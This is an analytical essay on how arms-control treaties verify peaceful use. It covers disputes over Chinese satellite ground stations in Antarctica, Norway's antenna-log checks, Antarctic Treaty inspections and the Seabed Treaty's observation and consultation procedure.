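Antarctica is a good place for a ground station, an antenna with electronics that sends commands to satellites and receives their data. Many imaging satellites circle the Earth from pole to pole. *The Road to Space Runs through the Poles* (Pincus and Marsh, 2026) explains that these orbits converge near the poles, so a station there can contact many satellites every day. Satellite navigation systems also benefit from stations in the far south. A receiver at a precisely known position can measure errors in the satellites' signals, and the system's operators use those measurements to correct the errors, which helps both fishing boats and guided missiles.

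The recent dispute over Chinese stations began with two projects in 2023. One was a plan for new antennas at Zhongshan to support ocean-monitoring satellites, with a large state aerospace company that the American government has designated a military entity as the contractor. The other was the Qinling station, then under construction. The CSIS study, published that April, noted that Qinling would include a satellite ground station and that its position might allow China to intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand. The station might also pick up telemetry, the data a rocket transmits in flight, from launch sites in both countries. Pincus and Marsh add that the Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military described Chinese research stations in Antarctica as "ostensibly used for legitimate scientific research" but able to support surveillance and intelligence work.

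China replied on 7 February 2024, the day Qinling opened, when a Reuters reporter asked the Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin about the claims regarding signals and telemetry. Wang said that China had built the station, and was operating it, "in full compliance with international rules and procedures", and that it would contribute to science and international cooperation (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2024*, 2024). China has also rejected the more general suggestion that its ground stations could be used for espionage, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China to build ground stations in Antartica to support ocean monitoring satellites*.

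The two sides applied different tests. The American claims were about effect, meaning what the antennas could do from that position. Wang spoke about lawful purpose and did not address what the antennas could receive. Both may be right, since a station that does only science can still be able to eavesdrop. Some of the equipment did not exist yet. In *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station*, a follow-up written after a Chinese expedition set out in November 2024, Funaiole still described Qinling's satellite antennas as planned.

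In the Lowy Institute's *China has a fifth station in Antarctica*, Claire Young, a former analyst for the Australian government, challenges the claims about the station's effect. She argues that Inexpressible Island is an inefficient and unreliable place for listening to Australia, when many countries in Southeast Asia and the Pacific are closer and Chinese satellites already pass overhead. She accepts that a ground station there would slightly improve the positional accuracy of China's maritime reconnaissance satellites. But the United States, Norway, India and South Korea also have ground stations of various kinds in Antarctica, and she doubts that China's advantage is large enough to justify risking the whole treaty system with an accusation.

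Young's argument about eavesdropping is convincing, but her threshold measures whether an accusation would be wise, not whether the activity is peaceful. A breach could be real but too small to be worth pursuing. She also points out that much depends on what is meant by a station "controlling" satellites. It could mean routinely checking a satellite's position, which she thinks more likely, or relaying targeting data, and the antenna would look the same from outside in either case.

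A station's effect can also change while its equipment stays the same. The Lowy Institute's *China's space technology advances, Antarctica's relevance may be frozen out* reports that Antarctic stations have become less important to the accuracy of BeiDou, China's navigation system, as China has gained stations in Africa and South America. Under a strict effect test, the same receiver might have been objectionable ten years ago and acceptable today, which would make it very hard for a government to plan a research station.

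In January 2026 American officials inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations without notice in the Larsemann Hills, where Zhongshan stands. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) quotes the State Department as saying the visit was meant to ensure compliance with rules including the ban on military activity. The treaty parties welcomed the inspection report in May, but the suspicion persists. In October, *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), a commentary from the Polish research centre OSW, still described Chinese research facilities in Antarctica as important to China's rivalry with the United States in space.

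Russia faces a similar accusation over its own navigation system, GLONASS. Chatham House's *Russia’s approach to Antarctica and the Southern Ocean* reports suspicions that Russia uses GLONASS equipment in Antarctica for military purposes, mostly to track missiles and improve its command of forces. Russian policymakers often complain that other countries are making the treaty system geopolitical. Russia has also made much the same charge against Norway. In 2025, according to Pincus and Marsh, its foreign ministry accused Norway of "showing blatant disregard" for the demilitarization clause of a separate treaty on Svalbard, the Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. The ministry included SvalSat, a large commercial ground station there, among what it called dual-purpose facilities.

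### Norway's working use test

Norway denies such charges, and its communications regulator, Nkom, also enforces a use test on SvalSat and on TrollSat, a station in Antarctica run by the same Norwegian company. The rules appear in Nkom's *Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard og i Antarktis* (2026), an inspection report in Norwegian. An operator may not exchange data with a satellite that has specifically military functions. It also may not handle a satellite's data if only military users will receive them or if the purpose is mainly military. The operator needs a permit for each satellite, and Nkom consults the foreign and justice ministries before granting one.

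The regulator, Nkom, checks compliance using the antennas' movements. A dish must turn to follow a satellite across the sky, and the operator must log each pass and send the steering records to Nkom every day. Software compares these records with orbital data from the American space surveillance service to calculate whether the named satellite was above the horizon at that moment and whether the dish was pointing at it. This should reveal cases where the operator named a weather satellite but the dish was following something else.

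In November 2025 the Norwegian regulator Nkom reviewed three months of TrollSat's records and found four cases in which an antenna had contacted a satellite without a valid permit. Nkom's report does not describe these satellites as military, and Nkom is following up with the company. This suggests the method can catch at least careless breaches. On Svalbard, where Norway is sovereign, a Russian polar institute also sends its antenna records to Nkom daily, and Nkom found nothing irregular in them. It is encouraging for the use test that a Russian state body submits to such checks despite the quarrel between the two governments. But no state has this licensing power over foreign stations in Antarctica, where the treaty froze the territorial claims.

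The records show which satellite the antenna followed but not who used the pictures afterwards, so the ban on mainly military data depends partly on what customers tell the regulator. If a satellite were missing from the American catalogue, Nkom would have nothing to compare the records with. When a regulator can't establish how data is used, it may consider who the customer is. Frontier India's *Amid hidden militarization charges, Norway rejects Svalbard satellite station’s military use* reports that Norway refused to let an American satellite that photographs clouds use the Svalbard station. According to Nkom, the US Air Force was funding the satellite, and the company's website described its goal as advancing military technology. Cloud pictures are useful to both farmers and bomber crews, so the source of the funding was probably better evidence of a military purpose than the pictures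 were.

### Sensors and cables on the seabed

Underwater microphones, called hydrophones, pick up whales, earthquakes and submarines in the same recording. In the 1990s the US Navy let scientists use its submarine-detection network to study whales and undersea eruptions. So knowing whether a navy or a university owns such a system reveals little about what it records. A test based on how the system is used is no more informative, because a scientist and a naval officer may be listening to the same recording. Cables pose a similar problem because a single fibre can carry both bank payments and military orders.

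A network of these sensors that finds missile submarines can threaten weapons the other side relies on to deter an attack, which matters far more than a slight gain in satellite accuracy. Yet the sensors are clearly lawful under the Seabed Treaty. As the American negotiators intended, a hydrophone passes the design test even if a navy built it purely for war, because it does not store, test or use a nuclear weapon.

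A navigation beacon on the seabed would be harder to classify. Suppose a navy installs one so that its submarines can fix their position before launching nuclear missiles. A critic could call it a facility for "using" such weapons. The navy would answer that the beacon helps any submarine navigate at any time, so it was not designed *specifically* for nuclear weapons. The navy could strengthen that answer by letting research vessels use the beacon too. States therefore have an incentive to add a second function to a facility when a treaty bans only those "specifically" designed for a weapon.

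### Chemical weapons and the value of quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, handles the same problem differently. Its *general purpose criterion* treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in "types and quantities" that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. The rule therefore covers newly invented toxic chemicals without any change to the treaty.

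Intent still determines whether an activity is permitted, as in the use test, but outsiders can check a state's stated intent against the quantity it holds. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs only a little nerve agent, whereas an army planning to use it in battle would need tonnes. The Convention limits each state's total holdings of the most dangerous listed chemicals to one tonne. An inspector who finds thirty tonnes does not have to establish the owner's intent, because no permitted purpose requires that much.

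Quantity is useful here because peaceful and military users need very different amounts, and an inspector can weigh what is there. It is less useful for chlorine, because water companies and factories hold so much that an army could divert some without noticeably changing the totals. It does not help detect an assassin, who needs only a trace of nerve agent. Antarctic antennas are closer to the assassin case, since one dish can serve both scientists and an air force. Counting dishes might still help in extreme cases. If a station declared one research satellite and had ten large dishes, other governments could reasonably ask why it needed the other nine.

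### What an outsider can judge without knowing intent

The design test is the most dependable for a government that knows nothing of another's intentions, provided that the prohibited object has a distinctive form and someone can get close enough to see it. The government can estimate a station's effect from a distance, using maps and engineering, but will usually learn only that the station could help an armed force. That may justify a closer look, but it does not establish a breach. Uniforms are also visible, but the presence of soldiers does not show whether an activity is prohibited, because the Antarctic Treaty allows military personnel to be used for peaceful purposes. Counting or weighing requires access and an agreed limit.

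Judging equipment by how it is used is the most accurate way to separate peaceful from military work, but an outsider can rarely do this alone. The state under suspicion has to open its containers or hand over its antenna records, so any treaty that allows military equipment for peaceful purposes needs a way to obtain such evidence. The Antarctic Treaty provides one by opening every station on the continent to inspection.

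## Inspection by right: how Antarctic stations are checked

The Antarctic Treaty set up *inspection by right*, under which parties agree in advance not to refuse inspectors access to their sites. A government can visit another country's station without suspecting a breach or giving a reason. States have used this right since 1963.

### The procedure

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, in the United Nations text, lets each consultative party appoint inspectors, called observers. Parties without consultative status must admit these observers but cannot appoint their own. In 2020 Australia inspected a station belonging to Belarus, which had no right to inspect an Australian station in return. Belarus was still asking for consultative status when the parties met in May 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

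Observers must be nationals of the country that appoints them. That country sends their names to the other consultative parties and later notifies those parties when the appointments end. The other parties therefore know that an inspection may be coming, but the treaty does not require the appointing country to announce where its observers will go.

An observer has "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica", including every station and its equipment. Ships and aircraft are open to inspection only where they load or unload cargo or people. An observer may inspect a ship's hold while the crew unloads crates, but Article VII gives no right to stop the same ship on the open sea.

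Consultative parties may also observe any area from the air. Australia has observed two Russian stations this way, Molodezhnaya in 2010 and Leningradskaya in 2011, according to the Australian Antarctic Division, which runs Australia's stations.

Under Article VIII, observers and their staff are subject only to the jurisdiction of their own country for anything they do in Antarctica as part of the job. If an American observer broke an instrument while inspecting a station in the sector that Chile claims, only the United States could prosecute, even though Chile regards the sector as its territory.

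The observers' reports go to the consultative parties under Article IX. These parties adopt measures only unanimously, so one reluctant state could have held up inspections by refusing to agree on the details. The drafters prevented this with a clause that lets parties use their treaty rights whether or not they have agreed on measures to facilitate them.

The parties adopted a checklist for inspections in 1995. According to its introductory note, *Inspections Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty*, the checklist is meant to help structure a visit and does not change the parties' rights.

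### Two inspections in early 2020

An American team and an Australian team inspected stations in the Antarctic summer of 2019–20. Muntean, who led the American team, describes how it worked in an article for CSIS. The State Department and the Coast Guard supplied national security experts, while two civilian science agencies sent specialists in polar operations and the environment. Every member was responsible for gathering information on all the topics. Before leaving, they read what the other governments had filed in the treaty's electronic database.

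The United States circulated the inspectors' names in December 2019 but did not disclose their destinations or aims. It told the three stations on its list about the inspections roughly 36 hours before the team reached its first site. Muntean describes this notice as a customary courtesy that reduces disruption to the stations' work and the risk of a transport emergency.

The team visited South Korea's Jang Bogo station, Italy's Mario Zucchelli station, a runway that Italy was building nearby, the Chinese construction site on Inexpressible Island and a specially protected area. It chose these sites only partly for arms control reasons. The Italian runway interested the Americans because it could take flights bound for McMurdo, 200 miles away, when bad weather there would otherwise send them back to New Zealand.

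The inspectors had access to every part of all three stations and found no weapons, explosives or military equipment. Although the Italian and South Korean stations had military personnel, the inspectors' report concluded that there were "no violations of Treaty provisions reserving Antarctica solely for peaceful purposes". The inspectors' main concern was that an accident at a neighbouring station might draw on McMurdo's limited resources, so they urged the Chinese station to communicate more with the Italian and South Korean stations.

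The Australian team travelled much farther. On 5 January it inspected Jang Bogo and the Chinese site on Inexpressible Island, and two days later it visited Germany's Gondwana station. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections* recounts that the team then flew some 2,000 kilometres to Australia's Casey station and went on to Davis, another Australian station. From Davis it reached China's Taishan station, high on the inland plateau, on 17 January. It went last to Molodezhnaya, where the Russians hosted the team. It carried out the inspection there from 25 January to 2 February and visited the Belarusian station between those dates.

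The two teams inspected the same Chinese building site within about two months of each other. There was little to see because the station, Qinling, was still four years from opening. The next American inspection, in January 2026, went to the Larsemann Hills instead. The clean result from 2020 is therefore weak evidence about the finished station and the antennas planned for it.

### Sixty years of inspections

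Muntean cites the treaty secretariat's count of 60 inspections between 1961 and early 2024. That count apparently leaves out an Australian inspection of French sites in December 2023, since he dates the latest inspections to February 2020. Adding that inspection and the American one of January 2026 would bring the total to at least 62, or about one a year.

*The utility of inspections*, an academic study of the record, counts 386 inspections since 1962, involving 23 of the 29 consultative parties. Its total probably differs from the secretariat's because the study seems to count every site, while the secretariat seems to count each expedition as one inspection. The Lowy Institute's figure of 11 on-site inspections for 2019–20 matches a count by site, with five sites on the American list and six on the Australian one.

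New Zealand carried out the first inspections in 1963, at two American stations, McMurdo and the South Pole. The United States followed in 1964 with a tour that included two Soviet stations. Twelve countries carried out inspections in the treaty's first three decades, and 22 did in the next three. The figures below are Muntean's, except for Australia's total, which comes from the Australian Antarctic Division.

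| Country | Inspections | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | Eight of the 13 inspections made before 1985, but only two between 2013 and early 2024 |
| Australia | 12 | Only one in the treaty's first 20 years; often goes outside the area it claims |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 138 sites, the most of any country; seven of the eight were joint |
| Argentina | 6 | All in the area it claims |
| Chile | 6 | All in the area it claims |
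| China | 2 | 1990 and 2015 |
| Russia | 2 | Both in 2012, jointly with the United States |

Even the American total is uncertain. Muntean put it at 17 in 2024, yet in 2026 Muntean called the Larsemann Hills visit the sixteenth.

It is harder to say what share of stations has never been inspected. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* counts around 80 stations, while the database of the national Antarctic programmes lists 114, most of them open only in summer. Six of the nine stations and ships that Australia inspected in 2020 and 2023 had never been inspected before, which suggests that the share is large. This sample overstates it, because some of the stations were new and inspectors have good reason to pick places that nobody has checked.

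If inspectors have visited six or seven sites a year on average, and there are 80 to 114 stations, they would reach a typical station roughly once every 15 years. The real interval is longer, because the 386 visits include places other than stations. France's Dumont d'Urville station went 28 years without an inspection before the Australians came in 2023. At Molodezhnaya, 37 years passed between visits on the ground.

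### Whether anyone has reported a breach

Muntean wants tougher monitoring, yet his review of the inspections mentions none that accused a state of breaking Article I. Inspectors have criticised stations for other things. In 2020, for example, the American team "strongly encouraged" China to submit a final environmental evaluation of its new station, and China did so in October 2021. This was a useful result, but China had no strong reason to withhold the paperwork.

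The accusations of military activity have come from outside the inspection reports. When the Americans visited the Larsemann Hills in January 2026, Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, told Newsweek that the administration believed China was militarising bases in Antarctica. He said undeclared members of the Chinese armed forces were there, probably along with staff of the Ministry of State Security. China Decoded's *Pole to Pole* (2026), a Newsweek newsletter that recalls the interview, notes that he offered no evidence. Sending soldiers without declaring them would break the notice rule, but it would break Article I only if their work was military.

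The American report on that visit probably did not accuse China of a breach. The treaty parties, which include China and decide by consensus, welcomed the report in May.

An inspector who found a breach could report it but could not order anyone to stop. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that the treaty has a secretariat in Buenos Aires but no administrative body to oversee how states carry it out. Under Article XI, the governments involved would have to negotiate or choose another peaceful method, and the case could go to the International Court of Justice only if all of them agreed. The accused state could also veto any measure at the consultative meeting. The most immediate penalty would be publicity, which the United States has helped make possible by publishing its inspection reports.

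The discussion of the reports is less public. *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) describes closed negotiations and a system that critics have long called secretive. The minutes of the May 2026 meeting came out in less than a month, possibly a record, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pushed for more openness.

### How much the inspections can catch

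Cost and weather are the most obvious limits on inspections. Muntean complains that the United States managed only one full inspection in the decade before he wrote. He recommends one every three to five years, with the expense shared through joint inspections, which other countries already carry out. In December 2012, Britain, the Netherlands and Spain together inspected 12 permanent bases, three unoccupied ones, three historic sites, five vessels and a wreck, according to the UK Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Antarctic Treaty Inspections Programme Report 2012* (2013). Inspections are also easier where stations are close together. A single trip to the Larsemann Hills took American officials to the stations of four countries.

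Another weakness is that visits are short. The British-led team covered its 24 sites in 14 days. Half a day at a base is enough to walk through the buildings and talk to the staff, but not to watch a season's work. Inspectors also study a station's declarations beforehand and can compare what they see with earlier reports, but this depends on good declarations, which many governments do not file.

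Muntean also argues that surprise inspections deter breaches. A state planning a missile site or a garrison could not know whether inspectors would arrive next month, and 36 hours would not be long enough to remove it. For something that large and permanent, occasional visits may be enough. But the absence of reported breaches does not prove that deterrence works, since there would also be none if nobody had wanted a military base in Antarctica.

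A few countries, notably the United States, Britain and Australia, do much of the inspecting, and states with territorial claims mostly inspect the areas they claim. The work has become somewhat more widely shared as the number of inspecting countries has grown from 12 to 22. Joint visits have also brought in states that might not have gone alone, such as Peru, which joined Britain and Australia for a tour of the Antarctic Peninsula in 2005.

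*The utility of inspections* recommends an independent inspectorate, a formal schedule, and compulsory reporting and follow-up through the consultative meetings. A 2015 editorial in *Antarctic Science*, *Failing to learn from inspections*, calls Antarctica "a self-policing continent", where each state applies its own laws to its activities.

An independent inspectorate would spread visits more evenly and could check friends' stations as readily as rivals'. However, the parties would have to agree unanimously to create it, and they might give it less freedom than each consultative party has now. The American negotiators of 1959 insisted on a right to inspect alone because they remembered how difficult joint inspections had been during the Korean War. Publishing a schedule would also remove the element of surprise, unless the parties fixed only the number of visits each year and kept the destinations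 secret.

There is little sign of shared enthusiasm for reforming inspections. In 2017 a working group of the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting asked governments how to organise them better. Nine countries and an environmental coalition replied, but China and Russia did not.

Inspectors cannot tell what equipment such as satellite antennas is used for, and more frequent visits would do little to change that. Article VII opens areas, installations and equipment in Antarctica to inspection but does not mention data files.

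Muntean replies that knowing what equipment is there is the first step to judging the risk. He recommends that governments analyse what past inspections recorded about telescopes and satellite installations, and send inspectors to key sites to check whether the declarations match. Inspectors would find an undeclared antenna this way, but not a second, undeclared user of a declared antenna. Article III also helps somewhat, because it obliges the parties to share their scientific results as far as is feasible. If a station has run a large instrument for ten years and published nothing from it, other governments have a reason to ask what it is for.

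Inspectors also increasingly check whether stations comply with the treaty's environmental protocol, which has been in force since 1998. Only one of the two American inspections between 2013 and early 2024 included national security officials. A team of biologists might not notice military equipment, such as a military radio.

*The utility of inspections* lists the environmental focus among the system's achievements, and there is a good arms control argument for it too. An inspector who wants to see how a station stores fuel and waste gets into most of its buildings without implying that anyone has broken the treaty. Governments can easily fix the weakness of this focus by choosing their teams well. An earlier American team combined officials from the U.S. State Department's verification and legal offices with environmental and science officials, and the mixed team of 2020 had a similar makeup.

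### Why states agreed to open their stations

The access looks remarkable for 1959, when the Soviet Union was refusing inspection almost everywhere else. It was possible partly because the stations held few secrets. Most of their work was scientific, and the same treaty committed the parties to exchange plans, staff and results. A Soviet station commander who showed an American around would reveal little that the two countries' scientists were not already supposed to share. The treaty also banned military measures, so no party could openly claim an exemption from inspection for a weapons programme there.

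Sovereignty was a harder problem, because some governments, including the United States, did not recognise the territorial claims. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) traces the American position to Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, who declared in the 1920s that the United States would not recognise sovereignty over areas that nobody could settle. Requiring inspectors to ask a claimant for permission would have meant recognising its claim, but if they had entered without permission, the claimant might have felt obliged to object to protect that claim.

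Article IV removed the difficulty by setting aside the dispute over territorial claims. Nothing in the treaty counts as giving up or recognising a claim, and no act while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken one. New Zealand could therefore let foreign inspectors into the area it claims without weakening its claim. The American team of 2020 went there without telling the New Zealand government where it was going. The official account of that visit, published by HSToday, presents inspections partly as a way to show that all of Antarctica is accessible despite the claims.

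Some of the claimants were also close enough to Antarctica to fear an attack from it, and they could not police the areas they claimed. According to Muntean, this is why they insisted on banning military measures and nuclear explosions. Inspection let them check a rival's station that they had no practical means of controlling.

The United States also wanted to show that inspections need not be hostile, because it hoped to use them in later agreements with the Soviet Union. Before the first American inspection in 1964, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the team that all the countries active in Antarctica had been "friendly and cooperative" and that American policy was to keep relations that way. The Soviet Union accepted inspections but showed little interest in carrying out its own. Muntean thinks its general opposition to inspection probably held it back, even though it wanted to know what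 its rivals were doing.

These conditions are rare. The parties have agreed not to argue about who owns the land under an Antarctic station, whereas a weapons laboratory or a data centre is usually on a state's undisputed territory.

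## Observation from outside, then consultation: the seabed procedure

An American inspector in Antarctica can walk into a Chinese station without giving a reason, but parties to the Seabed Treaty may only observe one another's installations from outside. A party that still has doubts must normally raise them with the owner, and in most cases an inspection can follow only if the owner agrees.

### Article III, step by step

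Suppose a Norwegian survey ship finds a steel structure the size of a warehouse on the Atlantic floor, 100 miles from land, and Norway learns that it is British. Under Article III of the seabed treaty, Norway may observe the structure as long as it does not interfere with the work there. It can lower a camera beside the walls or follow the supply ships, but it has no right to open a hatch. The right to observe begins 12 miles from the coast, so it would not cover anything Britain built closer to shore.

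If Norway still has "reasonable doubts", the two governments must consult to try to resolve them. Many cases would presumably end here, for example if Britain produced drawings showing that the object was a storage tank. If the doubts persist, Norway notifies all the other parties, and the governments concerned cooperate on "such further procedures for verification as may be agreed". These may include inspection of anything that could reasonably be a banned weapon or facility. Parties in the region, and any other party that asks, are entitled to take part. Norway, as the party that started the process, then sends a report to the others.

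The weak point is the phrase "as may be agreed". It means Norway can ask for an inspection but can't demand one because it suspects a breach, which would be a *challenge inspection*. Britain has to cooperate, but the treaty sets no deadline and has no rule for what happens if Britain rejects every proposal.

As a last resort, Norway may refer the matter to the UN Security Council if a "serious question" remains. Britain could veto any action there, just as Russia vetoed a 2024 resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States, Russia, France and China also have vetoes, so several of the countries most able to break the treaty could block a response. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, told the disarmament conference in 1970 that a party could go to the Council without consulting anyone first. The final text puts consultation first, although the UN Charter separately allows any member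 state to bring a dispute to the Council.

If Norway cannot tell who built the structure, it must notify the parties in the region and ask them and any other party about it. If these inquiries identify a party as the builder, the two governments consult as before. If they do not, Norway may inspect the structure, and it must invite the parties in the region and anyone else who wants to help.

This is the only case in which Article III allows an inspection without the owner's consent. A government that denied owning an installation to avoid questions would therefore let its rivals inspect it. But the owner might not be a party to the treaty. France has never joined, so it would not violate the treaty by placing a launcher on the ocean floor.

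### The quarrel over access

The Soviet draft of March 1969 would have allowed much more access, opening every seabed installation to any party that opened its own. It followed the Outer Space Treaty's rules for visiting bases on the Moon. According to FAS, the United States replied that such rules suited the Moon, where no country had claims, but would not be adequate for the seabed, where many countries already had claims and lawful work under way.

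James Leonard, the American delegate, added practical objections that October. Entering an installation in deep water would be difficult and expensive, he said, and the pressure outside could make an attempt to open it fatal. Few countries had the equipment to try. He distinguished entering a structure from approaching it, which any ship could already do under the freedom of the high seas, and he thought approaching was enough.

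The joint American and Soviet draft of 7 October 1969 gave each party a right to verify and included a promise to consult and cooperate, but it provided little detail. Leonard told the conference that this implied no right of access to installations and no duty to disclose lawful activities. The Indian delegate asked how anyone could exercise such a right if a nuclear power could keep its activities secret and its installations closed. George Ignatieff of Canada said the phrase "right to verify" could be interpreted in several ways, some of them "not very reassuring".

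Ignatieff proposed a sequence of steps to replace it. If consultation failed, the state with suspicions would give notice that it wanted to inspect, and it could go to the Security Council if the owner did not cooperate. A country without deep-sea equipment could ask another state for help, directly or through the UN Secretary-General.

Italy and the Netherlands also wanted to make verification more international, but both superpowers objected. Leonard preferred informal arrangements between states with interests in the same waters. The Czechoslovak delegate argued that neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the Outer Space Treaty had an international control body, and that one for the seabed would be expensive. Nobody knew what such a body would look like or how it would work at those depths.

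By April 1970 the sponsors had nevertheless accepted most of the Canadian sequence. Leonard said the revised Article III contained all of Canada's suggestions except the references to international procedures and the Secretary-General. The concession was smaller than it sounds, because Canada had revised its own paper in the meantime. Nigeria complained that the new version was weaker, particularly on states' rights of inspection on their continental shelves. The final treaty does allow verification through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations, but it does not set any up.

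Coastal states worried instead that foreign navies would use verification as a cover for prospecting on their continental shelves. Leonard answered that nobody could exploit the seabed "in an hour or two by a ghost ship in the night". The treaty requires inspecting states to show due regard for coastal states' rights on the shelf. India still went further than the text in 1977, claiming a sovereign right to inspect, remove or destroy any device another country placed on its shelf.

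### Whether a breach would be visible today

The United States argued for checking from outside on the assumptions that nuclear installations would be large, that their construction would be hard to hide, and that a minor breach would have little value. Each assumption was plausible in 1969, but the technology has changed since.

Leonard said that observers could identify a nuclear installation by its shape and operation, without going inside. Lord Chalfont, a British minister, accepted the proposed checks but inferred from Leonard's remarks that launchers for conventional missiles might look very similar or even identical to nuclear ones. The treaty does not ban conventional missiles, so an observer who found such a launcher would have reason to suspect a violation but no proof.

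Large structures are also less remarkable than they were. At the 1983 review conference, the Swedish delegate described new undersea oil production systems, some with chambers on the sea floor kept at atmospheric pressure. The delegate expected these systems to become very common and thought their combined civil and military use "a clear possibility". Today the Norwegian ship in the example would have good reason to assume it had found part of an oil or gas field. The delegate also mentioned small remote-controlled vehicles, which might lead to mobile weapons that would not have to be large and could lie on the bottom for a long time before their owner activated them.

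The premise was that construction would be hard to conceal because it would require sophisticated equipment, unusual engineering and a conspicuous fleet of support ships. Some delegates worried that a builder could keep observers away with the 500-metre safety zone that international law allows around installations on the continental shelf. Leonard thought a violator would hardly reveal the site by declaring a zone, and that others could watch from outside it anyway. This doesn't address the case of a government that declares the zone openly and claims the installation is a gas pump.

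Observers now have better tools, including next-generation sensors and uncrewed systems that, according to a United Nations paper on the oceans, "dramatically enhance our ability to explore and observe". But those who build seabed installations can use much of the same equipment. Iran's delegate said already in 1977 that states had become better both at checking installations and at placing them far from shore, and that a breach had therefore become more feasible.

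Sweden described how a state could avoid most of the visible work of placing missiles on the seabed. The state could build a watertight container full of missiles in its own territorial waters, where Article III gives nobody a right to observe. In a crisis it could tow the container out and lower it to the bottom. Other navies might see the tow, but they would have little time to find out what was inside, and a procedure that begins with consultation would be too slow.

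Small objects are even harder to notice. In September 2022 explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines on the floor of the Baltic, a busy sea surrounded by well-equipped navies, and no government had publicly reported the charges beforehand. Building a missile base would take far more work than placing a few explosive charges, but laying a single nuclear mine, which the treaty also bans, might not.

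Chalfont supported the premise that one or two weapons would not be worth the risk by observing that nobody would leave nuclear weapons unprotected. They would need guards, maintenance and links to their commanders, all of which would attract attention. Remote-controlled equipment has probably reduced the need for people on site, but a rival could still take an unattended warhead.

This premise has held up best because it depends more on strategy than on technology. A country with missile submarines gains very little from one more warhead on the sea floor. The premise is less convincing for a government that has only a few nuclear weapons and nowhere safe to hide them, or that wants to threaten a particular harbour.

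### Countries that could not look for themselves

Smaller states doubted from the beginning that they could detect a breach. The sponsors answered by allowing a party to verify with "the full or partial assistance" of any other party. If Malta suspected an American installation, for instance, it could ask the Soviet Union to send a ship.

This answer used the rivalry between the superpowers, since each had reason to help expose the other. But the small state would have to rely on its helper for both the pictures and the account of where they came from. It might also find no helper if the suspect was an ally of every country with the right equipment. In 1977 the Dutch delegate said that the Netherlands, and presumably most of the governments at the review conference, could not detect a violation and depended on the great powers for information. The delegate considered this acceptable for so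 limited a treaty, but not for a more ambitious one.

Japan wanted a consultative body of experts to establish the facts before any dispute reached the Security Council. The conference instead declared that parties already had the right to agree on ad hoc expert groups. The suspected state could still refuse, so the declaration added little to the existing text.

Canada supported the Japanese idea and warned that Article III should not become a precedent for agreements of a different kind. It thought nobody was likely to test the seabed procedure, but future arms control would need something better.

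### Three review conferences

The first review conference met in Geneva from 20 June to 1 July 1977 and concluded that the treaty had proved effective. Its final declaration noted "with satisfaction" that no party had needed to use the provisions on consultation, inquiries, outside help or referral to the Security Council. The Soviet delegate knew of no case that had even raised doubts. The American delegate had no evidence of a violation either, but said that the procedure's practical effectiveness remained untested.

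The treaty required this conference to take account of relevant technological developments, but the parties brought almost no information about them. The Dutch delegate found it hard to believe that there was nothing to report. In 1983 the second conference again called the treaty important and effective. The American, Soviet and British governments, the treaty's depositaries, told the conference that no technological development had affected the treaty's provisions. Several delegations rejected that statement, and the Swedish list of oil chambers, towed containers and remote-controlled vehicles shows why.

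The third conference, in September 1989, found that the parties had faithfully observed the ban. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1989), a draft General Assembly resolution on the results, all the parties also confirmed that they had placed no such weapons "outside the zone of application of the Treaty", which appears to mean the exempt strip along their own coasts. This assurance was useful because the Swedish method would start in that strip, but it rested entirely on governments' own reports.

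The General Assembly adopted a resolution that December asking the Secretary-General to report every three years on relevant technology, including dual-purpose technology, until a fourth review conference met. He was to rely on official sources and contributions from the parties. The results were meagre:

| Report | Governments whose replies it printed | What they offered on technology |
|---|---|---|
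| 1998 | Antigua and Barbuda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, United Kingdom | No new information |
| 2010 | Bulgaria, Qatar | Bulgaria reported no developments; Qatar sent general support |
| 2013 | Oman, Qatar | General support for disarmament |

In the United Nations' *General and complete disarmament* (1998), the Secretary-General wrote that the replies contained too little official material for him to report on the subject. The United Nations' *Further measures in the field of disarmament* (2010) reached the same conclusion. In it, Bulgaria said that it had none of the banned weapons and that there had "therefore" been no relevant technological developments. The United Nations' *Further measures in the field of disarmament* (2013) repeated the finding, and by then the fourth conference had still not met. The parties had agreed in 1989 to hold it no earlier than 1996. According to NTI, the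 Conference on Disarmament considered the matter in 1992 and saw no need for one.

The procedure beyond simple observation has therefore probably never been used. The 1977 declaration establishes that it was not used in the first five years. The later evidence is thinner, because the 1989 conference recorded compliance in general terms and few governments replied to the Secretary-General afterwards. Navies may well have observed one another's seabed installations many times, since they need no permission and do not have to tell anyone.

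### Why no known breach is weak evidence

As in Antarctica, the absence of known breaches does not prove that the checking deterred anyone. Perhaps nobody wanted to cheat, or someone cheated and nobody noticed.

Lack of motive is a strong candidate explanation for the absence of weapons on the seabed. If a few weapons there offered as little gain as the Americans assumed, and submarines did the same job better, governments would have stayed away whether or not anyone was watching. The British delegate in 1977 gave the treaty most of the credit for keeping missiles off the ocean floor. The treaty may deserve some credit, because a legal ban makes it harder for an admiral to argue for such a programme, but that would be an effect of the promise rather than the checking.

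The absence of reported violations is reasonable evidence that there is no large missile base on the seabed. Navies with sensitive equipment search the oceans for submarines anyway, so one of them would probably have come across such a base during construction. The absence of reports is very little evidence that there isn't a single mine, which they could easily have missed. A navy that did find something might also keep quiet to avoid revealing how good its sensors were.

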